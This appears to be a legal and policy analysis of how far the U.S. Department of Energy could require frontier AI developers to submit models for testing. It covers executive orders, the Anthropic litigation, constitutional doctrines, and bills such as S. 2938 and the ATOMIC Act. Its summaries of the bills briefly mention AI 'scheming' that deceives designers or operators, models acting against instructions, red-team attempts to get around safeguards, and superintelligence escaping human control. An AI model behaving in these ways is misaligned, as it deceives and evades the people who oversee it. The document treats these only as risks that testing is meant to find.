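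Of the four demands, the order addresses notification and access, and both are voluntary. Its security provisions require officials who receive a model to protect its confidentiality and intellectual property, but the order sets no standard for how the developer protects its own weights. It also sets no penalty for a developer that skips the process or releases a model before the testers have finished.

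Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. DOE therefore could not cite the order as authority to hold back a release. But the disclaimer covers only that section and does not limit other laws. Ten days later, for example, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's models.

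The order has also drawn criticism for concentrating too much authority in the NSA, which helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends having independent research centers check the assessments and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centers it names work mainly for the Pentagon. DOE's laboratories have similar secure facilities and could do the same work, but DOE would have to negotiate a role in a process that other agencies control.

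### The August framework and its participants

The White House met the order's August 1 deadline for designing the voluntary framework. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DOE has a role in it.

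Citing people familiar with the policy, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that it would focus on the most advanced products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. They noted that these models did not yet match the best American ones. But if a downloadable model could reveal nuclear weapons secrets, DOE would need to know before publication, while an injunction could still help, and DOE would not find out through this framework.

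White House staff went over the framework with major technology companies on August 4, but attending a meeting does not commit a company to submit its models. The government has published no list of participants. The clearest public list of companies making safety promises to the White House is the list of signatories to a separate document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September after a meeting with the President, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

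"Morally binding" is accurate because DOE could do little if a signatory broke its word. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that misleads customers with a false public promise, but the Secretary of Energy has no such power.

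## How courts would test a broader claim of authority

Suppose the Secretary of Energy stopped inviting cooperation and ordered every frontier developer to send its models to a national laboratory for testing before release. The Secretary would probably cite the Atomic Energy Act, the Defense Production Act and the general powers granted by the DOE Organization Act. If a developer sued, it would probably win because none of these laws authorizes general testing of AI models. The court would normally consider constitutional arguments only if it found that a statute authorized the order.

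### Who can sue, and when

A company that sues must show that the order harms it and that a court ruling could remedy the harm. A developer that has to hand over its most valuable product can easily show both. A customer, such as the firm that sued over the Commerce Department's export order, would also have to show that the testing disrupted the service it buys.

The company also needs a final decision to challenge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs most suits against federal agencies, an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. A binding order would qualify, and the company could challenge it without disobeying it first. A letter asking for voluntary testing would not qualify. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore wetlands on their building lot.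 The government argued that the couple had to wait for the agency to sue them, while possible fines grew by up to $75,000 a day. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could sue immediately.

Officials can't avoid review by acting informally. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced online that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government later conceded that he had no power to order this, but argued that his post was not a final action. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the post was final because it was unqualified and took effect immediately.

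DOE lost in the same case. It was one of eight agencies besides the Pentagon that ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products after a directive from the President. The agencies called this "internal IT housekeeping", but Judge Rita Lin held that they had violated section 558(b) of the APA, which forbids agencies from issuing orders that the law does not authorize. The Commerce Department and NASA won on this point because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

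### Whether a statute covers the order

If no statute covered the order, the Secretary would have to rely on the President's own powers and distinguish *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel seizure case. President Truman lost that case partly because Congress had rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed such seizures. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill that would make testing in a DOE program mandatory, and the company could cite that bill as a sign that DOE lacks the power today. But courts give little weight to Congress's failure to pass a bill, so this would only support the company's other arguments.

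A developer could still lose under *Youngstown*. The California court rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* claim because the company had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies to stop using its products. But that directive concerned the government's own purchases, and an order to hand over a private company's product looks much more like the steel mill seizure.

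The Secretary's lawyers would therefore concentrate on the statutes, where *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) has made their job harder. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference. In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies challenged a rule that made some herring boats pay up to $710 a day for the observers who monitored their catch. The law let the agency require observers but did not say that herring boats had to pay for them. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in that case, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from an agency's expertise, especially if its reading is old and consistent. DOE has no long-standing reading of any of its statutes that covers AI testing.

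Under the major questions doctrine, even a plausible reading of a statute may not be enough. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to set power plant emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually based these limits on improvements at individual plants, such as cleaner equipment, but in 2015 it read the phrase to allow limits that would shift the country's electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court accepted that a "system" could mean this in theory, but required clear authorization from Congress for a decision of such importance. It noted that the agency had found this power in a rarely used provision and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

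The Court applied similar reasoning in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* in February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets a President who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Six justices held that those words did not authorize tariffs. "Regulate" appears in a list of nine verbs, none of which concerns raising money, and no earlier President had used the law for tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, while Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

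The company could therefore win without the doctrine. DOE's strongest textual basis is the power to inspect "property" in section 705 of the DPA. The neighboring words cover reports, records and testimony, all of which reveal facts that already exist. DOE could reply that a test is closer to an inspection than a tariff is to a regulation, because a test also reveals facts. Even if a court agreed, section 705 doesn't let officials keep a product off the market while they inspect it.

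The order would also be a strong candidate for the major questions doctrine. A week of testing might be a small burden, but an official who can require it before every release can delay products that much of the economy depends on. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers might achieve some of its goals. A court could similarly strike down the general order and leave DOE free to act against a specialist model trained on secret reactor designs.

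### Whether the procedure was lawful

An order that covers every developer is effectively a rule, so DOE would normally have to take public comments first and respond to the important ones. If the rule was likely to affect the economy substantially, the DOE Organization Act would also require DOE to let people present their views orally. The DPA has its own procedure, which requires at least 30 days for comments. Officials can issue a temporary rule without waiting if they find that circumstances are urgent and compelling, but they must take comments before making it final.

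The Secretary would also need evidence and a genuine explanation. In the California case, the Pentagon's whole rationale for declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk was in a four-page memo, which an official wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The same official was negotiating with Anthropic, and emailed the company the day after the designation saying they were "very close" to a deal. The court found the decision arbitrary and the stated reasons apparently a pretext. DOE could avoid this by having its laboratories document the danger before it acts, and by explaining why voluntary testing had not worked and why it chose its threshold.

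The Secretary might try to avoid rulemaking by sending orders to one company at a time, but each company would then have reason to ask why he had singled it out. After the June export order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, because the government had not explained why it treated other developers' models differently.

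### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business refused to let a federal safety inspector into his work area without a warrant. A statute authorized the inspection, but the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant if the owner objected. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the inspector does not need evidence of a violation if he chose the business under a general, neutral plan.

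An exception covers closely regulated industries, whose owners expect inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court let police search a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant. The Court required a substantial government interest, a need for warrantless inspections, and a statute that limited when and how officers could search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it listed the only four industries it had placed in this category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which governments have regulated for centuries. AI developers fit the category even less well, because they face few federal rules.

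Instead of entering a company's building, DOE could demand a copy of the model, and a court might treat that demand like a subpoena. DOE would then not need a warrant, but the demand would have to be relevant to a lawful inquiry and not unreasonably broad. Before facing penalties, the company would also need a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge. These limits would affect how DOE tested models but would not prevent a well-designed testing program.

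### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get approval for its pesticides. The agency planned to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government could owe compensation for data Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law guaranteed confidentiality. The government owed nothing for data submitted later, because by then companies could see from the law how the agency would use it.

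Model weights are valuable mainly because competitors do not have them. If DOE tested a model, kept the weights secret and then deleted its copy, the company would keep most of that value and have a weak takings claim. The claim would be much stronger if DOE shared the weights with a rival that worked with the laboratories. Even then, the usual remedy is money, so the risk of a takings claim would be more likely to make DOE careful than to stop the tests.

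### Code and model output as speech

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights or its answers. The 1990s ruling that protected Daniel Bernstein's encryption code has little value as precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case and never issued a new decision. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

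DOE could more easily defend an order that only required testing, since the company could still publish whatever it liked. An order to withhold the model until DOE approved it would raise a prior restraint problem, as in the *Progressive* case. The company would argue that DOE was deciding which ideas the public could receive. DOE would do better to identify a specific danger, such as working instructions for a weapon, than to cite a general fear of what the model might tell people.

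The First Amendment also forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions, whether or not code is speech. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in a parallel case, attributing the Pentagon's action to a dispute over contract terms rather than the company's speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). A testing order that applied equally to every developer would be much less vulnerable to a retaliation claim.

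### The government's best replies

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) is also the best recent support for judicial deference on national security. Two of three judges upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also excused the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change the Secretary's mind.

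The two Anthropic rulings differ partly because they involved different statutes. The California case involved an older law that covers only sabotage and similar acts by an "adversary", and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of that law. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the broader reading could let officials coerce contractors. DOE would cite the D.C. Circuit's decision to argue that judges should be slow to question a security assessment. But the Pentagon was choosing what to buy, while DOE would be controlling what a company sells to others.

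The decision may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words described different threats.

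The government would next argue that Congress writes defense laws broadly on purpose. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by two other justices, made this argument in his dissent from the tariff decision, *Learning Resources*. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court found that a law authorizing "necessary and appropriate force" after the September 11 attacks allowed the military to detain an American citizen, although the law did not mention detention. The DPA uses similar language. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws in *Learning Resources*. He also rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, but his reasoning depended on the President having no tariff power of his own in peacetime. That leaves room for argument about other security powers, although it would be difficult to describe the sale of an American model to American customers as foreign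 affairs.

The most effective reply may be that a company that sues can wait months for a decision, and its model may be out of date by then. Anthropic sued in March 2026, and its D.C. Circuit case was still going in November. In April, the court refused to suspend the exclusion, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, however, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that the Pentagon's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

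A developer may also have reason to settle because it wants federal contracts, land or help with security. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), written for the Cato Institute, calls the voluntary testing process "a licensing system in disguise". It notes that OpenAI delayed a model after a reported White House request, and that Anthropic negotiated privately to end the export controls. Both companies may have preferred a quick resolution to going to court, even if they had a strong legal case. DOE could therefore get several months of testing from an order it could not defend in court.

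### What a new statute would change

Congress could remove the company's best objection by passing a law that names the Secretary of Energy, defines the models covered and expressly requires developers to submit them, though other objections would still partly apply.

| Objection | What Congress could fix | What the company could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| DOE has no authority | Give the Secretary a clear power to test models or delay their release | A particular model or test falls outside the statute |
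| DOE used the wrong procedure | Set faster procedures for urgent cases | The decision was arbitrary or the company had no fair chance to respond |
| The inspection was an illegal search | Authorize tests and limit their scope | DOE needed a warrant or had to allow a challenge first |
| DOE took trade secrets | Set rules for confidentiality and compensation | DOE disclosed or used the model in a way that requires payment |
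| The order restricted speech | Set narrow standards, short deadlines and quick court review | The government had no sufficient reason to block this release |

The statute would also have to deal with rapid technical change. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* identifies the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference as obstacles to updating regulatory definitions quickly. If Congress wrote a computing threshold into the law without letting DOE change it, a developer could train a more dangerous model with less computing and have no obligations to DOE under the law. Congress could fix this by expressly authorizing DOE to revise the threshold, provided it also limited how DOE could use that power.

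Congress could not settle the property question just by making disclosure a condition of selling a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government relied on *Monsanto* to defend a program that made raisin growers give up part of their crop to sell the rest. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison, writing that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack" and that selling them was not a special government benefit. Developers would argue that the same reasoning covers their models, and DOE would respond that models are dangerous, as pesticides are. Congress would help DOE by putting evidence of that danger in the statute.

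## Bills that would give the department an AI role in law

Since 2024, members of Congress have proposed two kinds of AI legislation for DOE. One would create and fund research programs, including research on AI risks, without requiring anything of private companies. The other would make the largest developers submit to testing, which would give DOE the statutory authority it lacks today. Congress has passed none of them.

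### Bills that fund research

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act*, S. 4664, in July 2024. It would have created a program called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology. DOE would have collected training data, built computers and developed its own AI models, with at least eight research centers at the national laboratories and 500 new researchers. The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in an appropriations law.

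The Senate Energy Committee removed that figure from the version it sent to the full Senate in November 2024. It also removed a guarantee of at least $30 million a year for each research center. DOE would still have had to run the program, but with whatever money Congress gave it each year.

Both versions would have directed the Secretary to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. DOE would have drawn up a list of dangerous abilities, including generating nuclear weapons information, writing malware, deceiving a human operator and acting against people's intentions. The committee's version also listed vulnerability to hackers who steal or corrupt data.

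The Secretary could not have made a company provide a model for this work. S. 4664 required the Secretary only to "seek to establish partnerships with private companies", so the example company could have ignored the program. The bill defined frontier AI to include any model with more than a trillion parameters (individual weights), but attached no duties to that definition.

Representatives Brandon Williams and Suzanne Bonamici introduced a smaller House bill that September, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, or H.R. 9671. It would have authorized $300 million for each fiscal year from 2025 through 2030, or $1.8 billion in total. DOE would have funded research at universities, laboratories and companies, including on AI safety, and built at least one testbed for energy-efficient data centers.

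Its risk duties were lighter than those in the Senate bill. The Secretary would have reviewed DOE's own risk policies and worked with other agencies on a list of AI risks relevant to the department. The Secretary would also have set up a faster way to approve partnerships that involve sharing sensitive private data, which might have helped a developer that wanted DOE to test its model. Research funding could have come with conditions, but no company would have had to apply for it.

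Both bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Williams lost his seat in the November 2024 election and became head of NNSA the following year.

### Bills to codify the Genesis Mission

President Trump later started a similar research effort without waiting for Congress. His order of November 24, 2025 put DOE in charge of the Genesis Mission, in collaboration with the White House science office (Babin, 2025, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*). Eight days later, Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah introduced the GENESIS Act, which would give the order "the force and effect of law" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Kennedy's office presented the bill as a way for the national laboratories to combine AI, scientific data and leading researchers in one system.

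Codifying the order would make the program harder to end, because a later President can revoke an order but not a statute. The tasks that the order assigns to officials would become the Secretary's statutory duties, but DOE would not gain power over AI companies. A developer would still take on obligations only by signing an agreement. As of January 2026, the bill had two Republican cosponsors and Congress had taken no action on it, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*.

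Making the order law would not by itself pay for the program. In July 2026, the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in it (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026). In November, program head Darío Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). S. 4664 as introduced would have given DOE's AI work its own authorization, which might have reduced its competition with other research for money.

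A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would give DOE a more modest role. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set up testbeds with federal laboratories and private partners to evaluate AI models' capabilities and weaknesses, and would organize a public hackathon. The testbeds would not give DOE a right to obtain models.

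### Which developers S. 2938 would cover

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went much further in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced on September 29, 2025. It would require developers to take part in a DOE testing program and would fine those that refused.

The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This requirement would keep DOE from extending its own power to smaller companies, but it would also make the threshold slow to change as training becomes more efficient.

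The definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. If a start-up downloaded a published model above the threshold and substantially retrained it, the start-up would have the same duties as the company that built the original.

A company also counts as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, so DOE could ask for information before the model exists. But the bill doesn't separately require developers to tell DOE about a planned run or a finished model. The department would have to learn about the model some other way, or argue that the general duty to participate includes this notice. Congress could easily fix this by requiring developers to register.

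### What DOE could demand under S. 2938

Section 4 of S. 2938 would require each covered developer to participate in the program and to give the Secretary, on request, the materials needed to carry it out. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software through which people use it, and details of its training and design.

S. 2938 would settle most of the argument over access because it names the weights, whereas the Defense Production Act mentions only "property". A developer could still argue that DOE didn't need a particular item. For example, testers can find out whether a model gives dangerous answers without a copy of its training data, which might include licensed books or customers' conversations. The developer might also offer to run the tests on its own computers so that it wouldn't have to hand over the weights.

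The program would offer classified tests of how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Testers would have to try to get around the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those expected from real attackers. DOE would also arrange independent assessments where feasible and give each participant a formal report.

The bill's definition of an adverse incident covers far more than DOE's usual work. It includes threats to critical infrastructure and an adversary's use of AI as a weapon, which DOE's laboratories already study. It also includes "scheming", in which a model deceives its designers or operators, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. A weapons laboratory has no special knowledge of the labor market, and briefly questioning a model would not show how many jobs it will eliminate.

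A loss-of-control scenario, another type of incident, includes a system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that wording covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200. The breadth does limited harm while the tests lead only to reports, but it would matter much more if Congress later required a good result before a system could be released.

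Hawley and Blumenthal designed the program partly to prepare for such a law. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would include recommendations on licensing and proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. DOE would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks and could escape their control), "including potential nationalization". The bill gives the Secretary no power to carry out any of these options.

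### A duty to participate, but not to pass

A developer could not deploy a covered model unless it had met the two duties in section 4. To "deploy" a model means to release it, sell it or provide access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights. The ban would therefore apply even if a developer gave early access to only a few trusted customers. Using the model internally would not count as deploying it, but the developer would still have to take part in the testing.

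The ban depends only on whether the developer participated, regardless of how the model performed. If DOE found that the example company's model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, the company would receive a report describing the risk and possible safety measures, and could then release the model unchanged. S. 2938 does not let the Secretary set a passing score or forbid the release.

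The government could still use the test results under other laws. S. 2938 would give DOE the access it may need to prove that a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets. If the testers found Restricted Data in the model's answers, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. DOE has no comparable law for the nerve agent. The Commerce Department might also cite the results to justify export controls, since the bill does not limit their use to research.

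The bill also leaves unclear how long testing could delay a release, because it does not define "participate" or give DOE a deadline for finishing a test. A company could argue that it had complied once it had handed over everything DOE asked for. DOE could argue that participation lasts until the tests are over. If a court agreed with DOE, a shortage of testers could delay a model for months, even if no official had found the model dangerous. The company's best textual argument would be that the program must "offer" testing, a word that fits a service better than a condition of release.

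A similar problem would arise before the program exists. DOE would have 90 days to establish it, but the ban would apply as soon as the President signed the bill, because the bill sets no later start date. Since "deploy" includes providing access, the ban could also cover existing models. Read strictly, the bill might require companies to withdraw those models until there was a program to join. A court would probably avoid that result, because Congress rarely requires companies to do something impossible, but a clear start date would remove the doubt.

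The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The duties and the ban have no separate end date, but a developer could not participate in a program that had ended.

S. 2938 would do the least on security. DOE would recommend ways to contain dangerous models, and its findings would inform later standards. The example company could ignore the recommendations and keep its weights on a poorly protected server without breaking the law.

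### Who would impose the fines

A developer that refused to participate, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no maximum and no criteria for going above the minimum. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, more than twice the cost of renting the chips for the example training run. A small developer could hardly survive that, but one with billions of dollars in revenue might pay if it badly wanted to beat a competitor to market.

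S. 2938 does not specify who would impose the fine. Congress often expressly gives an agency the power to impose fines, with rules for notice, a hearing and an appeal. Without such rules, the Justice Department would probably have to sue the developer in a federal district court, which can hear cases over fines under any act of Congress.

Even if Congress expressly authorized DOE to impose the fine, a court might not uphold that power. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties. A developer would argue that the same right applies to fines of $1 million a day. It might also question whether the fine is civil or criminal, because Congress often uses "shall be fined" in criminal laws, but the bill does not require any particular state of mind.

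A more practical problem is that S. 2938 does not provide for an injunction. If a company announced that it would publish an untested model's weights the next morning, a fine would start to accumulate only after the violation, when other people could already have copies. The government could still ask a court to stop the release, but an express provision like the one in the Atomic Energy Act would strengthen its case.

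### Confidentiality and appeals

DOE would receive some of the most valuable trade secrets in the economy, but the bill has no rules for protecting them. It does not specify where DOE must store the weights, who may see them or when DOE must delete its copy. The tests would be classified, but classifying them would not automatically classify the company's own code.

Other laws would provide some protection. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authorization, and agencies can withhold confidential business information when they answer public records requests. But contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, and a court might not treat their staff or the independent assessors as federal employees under the trade secrets law.

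Developers would also worry about theft. According to the committee version of S. 4664, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Most visiting scientists have no access to classified computers, and DOE could store model weights as securely as weapon designs. Developers would still want the statute to require that security, particularly because they could not refuse to hand over the weights.

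If DOE shared a developer's weights with a competitor, the lack of a confidentiality guarantee in S. 2938 could also weaken the developer's claim to compensation under the *Monsanto* ruling.

The bill has no appeals process. Under the APA, a company could still challenge a formal demand for its weights. Challenging a test that went on too long would be harder, because although a court can order an agency to act if it has unreasonably delayed, judges tend to be patient when Congress has set no deadline. A company that refused a demand while it sued would also risk penalties of $1 million a day, so its lawyers would first ask the court to suspend the demand.

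S. 2938 also does not authorize any money. To test several frontier models a year, DOE would need testers with security clearances and a great deal of computing power. Without new money, it would have to take them from other work.

### The Blackburn draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has included a similar framework in a much larger 2026 draft. According to her office's table of contents, Title VI has three sections: definitions, an "obligation to participate" with enforcement and penalties, and an advanced AI evaluation program. Hawley and Blumenthal used the same headings for the main sections of S. 2938.

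The draft also covers children's use of AI companions, developers' liability for harm and the relationship between federal and state AI laws. Including mandatory testing in a large package could get it a vote that it would not get alone. But senators who support testing might vote against the package because of its other provisions. State AI laws are an obvious point of dispute, since companies want Congress to override them and many state officials do not.

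### The ATOMIC Act

In July 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), known as the ATOMIC Act, or H.R. 9965. The bill would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish a narrower program to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks.

The bill would restore much of the testing role that NNSA lost under President Trump's NSPM-11 memorandum in June and write that role into law.

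According to Deseret News (2026), an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating Restricted Data or giving help likely to serve an unlawful nuclear weapons effort. Testers can look for both by questioning the model and checking its answers. The definition also covers losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities, and scheming related to them. Testers would have to study these in simulations, since no one would connect an untested model to a real stockpile.

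Under the bill, an incident also includes a foreign adversary or terrorist group gaining unauthorized access to an AI system. That risk depends more on the developer's physical security, networks and staff than on the model. To evaluate it, NNSA would have to examine the developer's security, which could give the government a reason to ask how the developer protects its weights.

The choice of NNSA fits a restriction Congress placed on the agency in the defense law for fiscal year 2026. AGORA's *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the National Nuclear Security Administration* identifies it as section 3117. The U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* lets NNSA spend its AI research and development funds only on its nuclear security missions. Testing models for weapons secrets clearly serves those missions, but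 testing them for effects on jobs, as S. 2938 would require, does not. DOE could still run the broader program, because the restriction does not stop it from setting up a national security AI program outside NNSA.

### Who would have to comply with the ATOMIC Act

Sources differ on which developers the ATOMIC Act would cover. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs' office, the bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the past five years. Deseret News reports that the bill would cover developers that either invested that much or used an enormous amount of computing.

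The newspaper also reports that the bill defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26 operations "per second". A computer that fast would need about 250 billion of today's advanced chips, so the threshold presumably refers to the total for a training run, as it does in S. 2938. The two accounts would be consistent if the bill used computing to decide which models count as advanced AI and spending to decide which developers must submit them, but a developer would then have to meet both tests.

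The difference could decide whether the example company is covered. Its model exceeds 10^26 operations, but renting the chips for the run would cost only about $140 million. If the company had spent $1 billion on AI in the past five years, it would be exempt under the sponsors' account but covered under the newspaper's. A spending test also raises accounting questions, such as whether to count a data center that the company uses partly for other business.

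Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News that smaller companies were left out because testing the large models would effectively test the small ones too. He argued that many smaller companies, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, train their models on the answers of larger companies' models.

This is a weak argument for a nuclear program. A small developer can train its model on additional nuclear data or leave out the larger company's safeguards. DeepSeek also trains its own models. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, using 37 billion parameters for each piece. At the usual six operations per parameter, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A test of an American model would not show what V3 had learned from its own training data.

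### Duties and penalties in the ATOMIC Act

Covered developers would give NNSA "the secure access and technical information necessary for meaningful evaluations", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The bill would also protect trade secrets and other proprietary information, which S. 2938 does not. DOE would report to Congress within a year on the risks it had found and whether more legislation was needed, and then every year until the program ended after seven years.

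The sponsors' summary mentions neither a fine nor a ban on releasing untested models. Deseret News describes the tests as taking place before public deployment but also mentions no penalty. If the bill has none, it lacks the last of the four links that make a demand enforceable. A developer that refused access would then break the law but might face little more than criticism from Congress.

Congress could fix that by placing the program in the Atomic Energy Act, which already lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. It would not need to write a new system of penalties.

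The sponsors describe the bill differently. Jacobs calls its measures "common-sense guardrails". Caprio told Deseret News that giving outsiders a look at a model is "not putting guardrails on it", and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. Caprio's description better fits the published summaries, which mention tests and reports but no limit on what a company may release.

### The example company under both bills

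The two bills would support different parts of the four demands. The entries for the ATOMIC Act follow the sponsors' summary.

| | S. 2938 | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company covered? | Yes, because its model exceeds 10^26 operations | Only if it has invested $2 billion in AI development over five years |
| Notify the government | No separate duty to register, but it must answer DOE's requests | It must provide technical information for the tests |
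| Give access for testing | Yes, including the weights if DOE needs them | Yes, for nuclear risks |
| Adopt security measures | Recommendations only | NNSA would help develop protocols and technical standards, with no stated duty to follow them |
| Delay or withhold release | Yes, until it participates, but not because of a bad result | No stated power |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | None stated |

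Suppose the company's model contained no dangerous information about nuclear weapons but could help someone design a virus. Under S. 2938, DOE could test for that ability and report it, because the bill's listed risks include use as a weapon by an adversary. The company could still release the model after the test. Under the ATOMIC Act, NNSA would have no mandate to look for that ability.

The ATOMIC Act would not ban a model's release, but if NNSA's tests showed that the model revealed a weapon secret, the results could support an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. NNSA would have those results only if the company had given it access.

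### Arguments for and against

Supporters want Congress to learn what advanced models can do before it decides how to regulate them. This is the stated purpose of S. 2938, and Maloy told Deseret News that she wanted to prepare for risks without over-regulating AI. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, has endorsed the ATOMIC Act.

Mandatory tests have a clear advantage over agreements, because a developer that suspects its model is dangerous has the most reason to avoid a voluntary test, and one that agrees can negotiate what the testers see. If every developer must participate, DOE can compare models by the same methods and notice when a new one is much riskier than the others. The case for having DOE do the testing is strongest for nuclear weapons, where other agencies lack the necessary secrets, and weakest for labor markets, so it does not show that DOE should do all of it.

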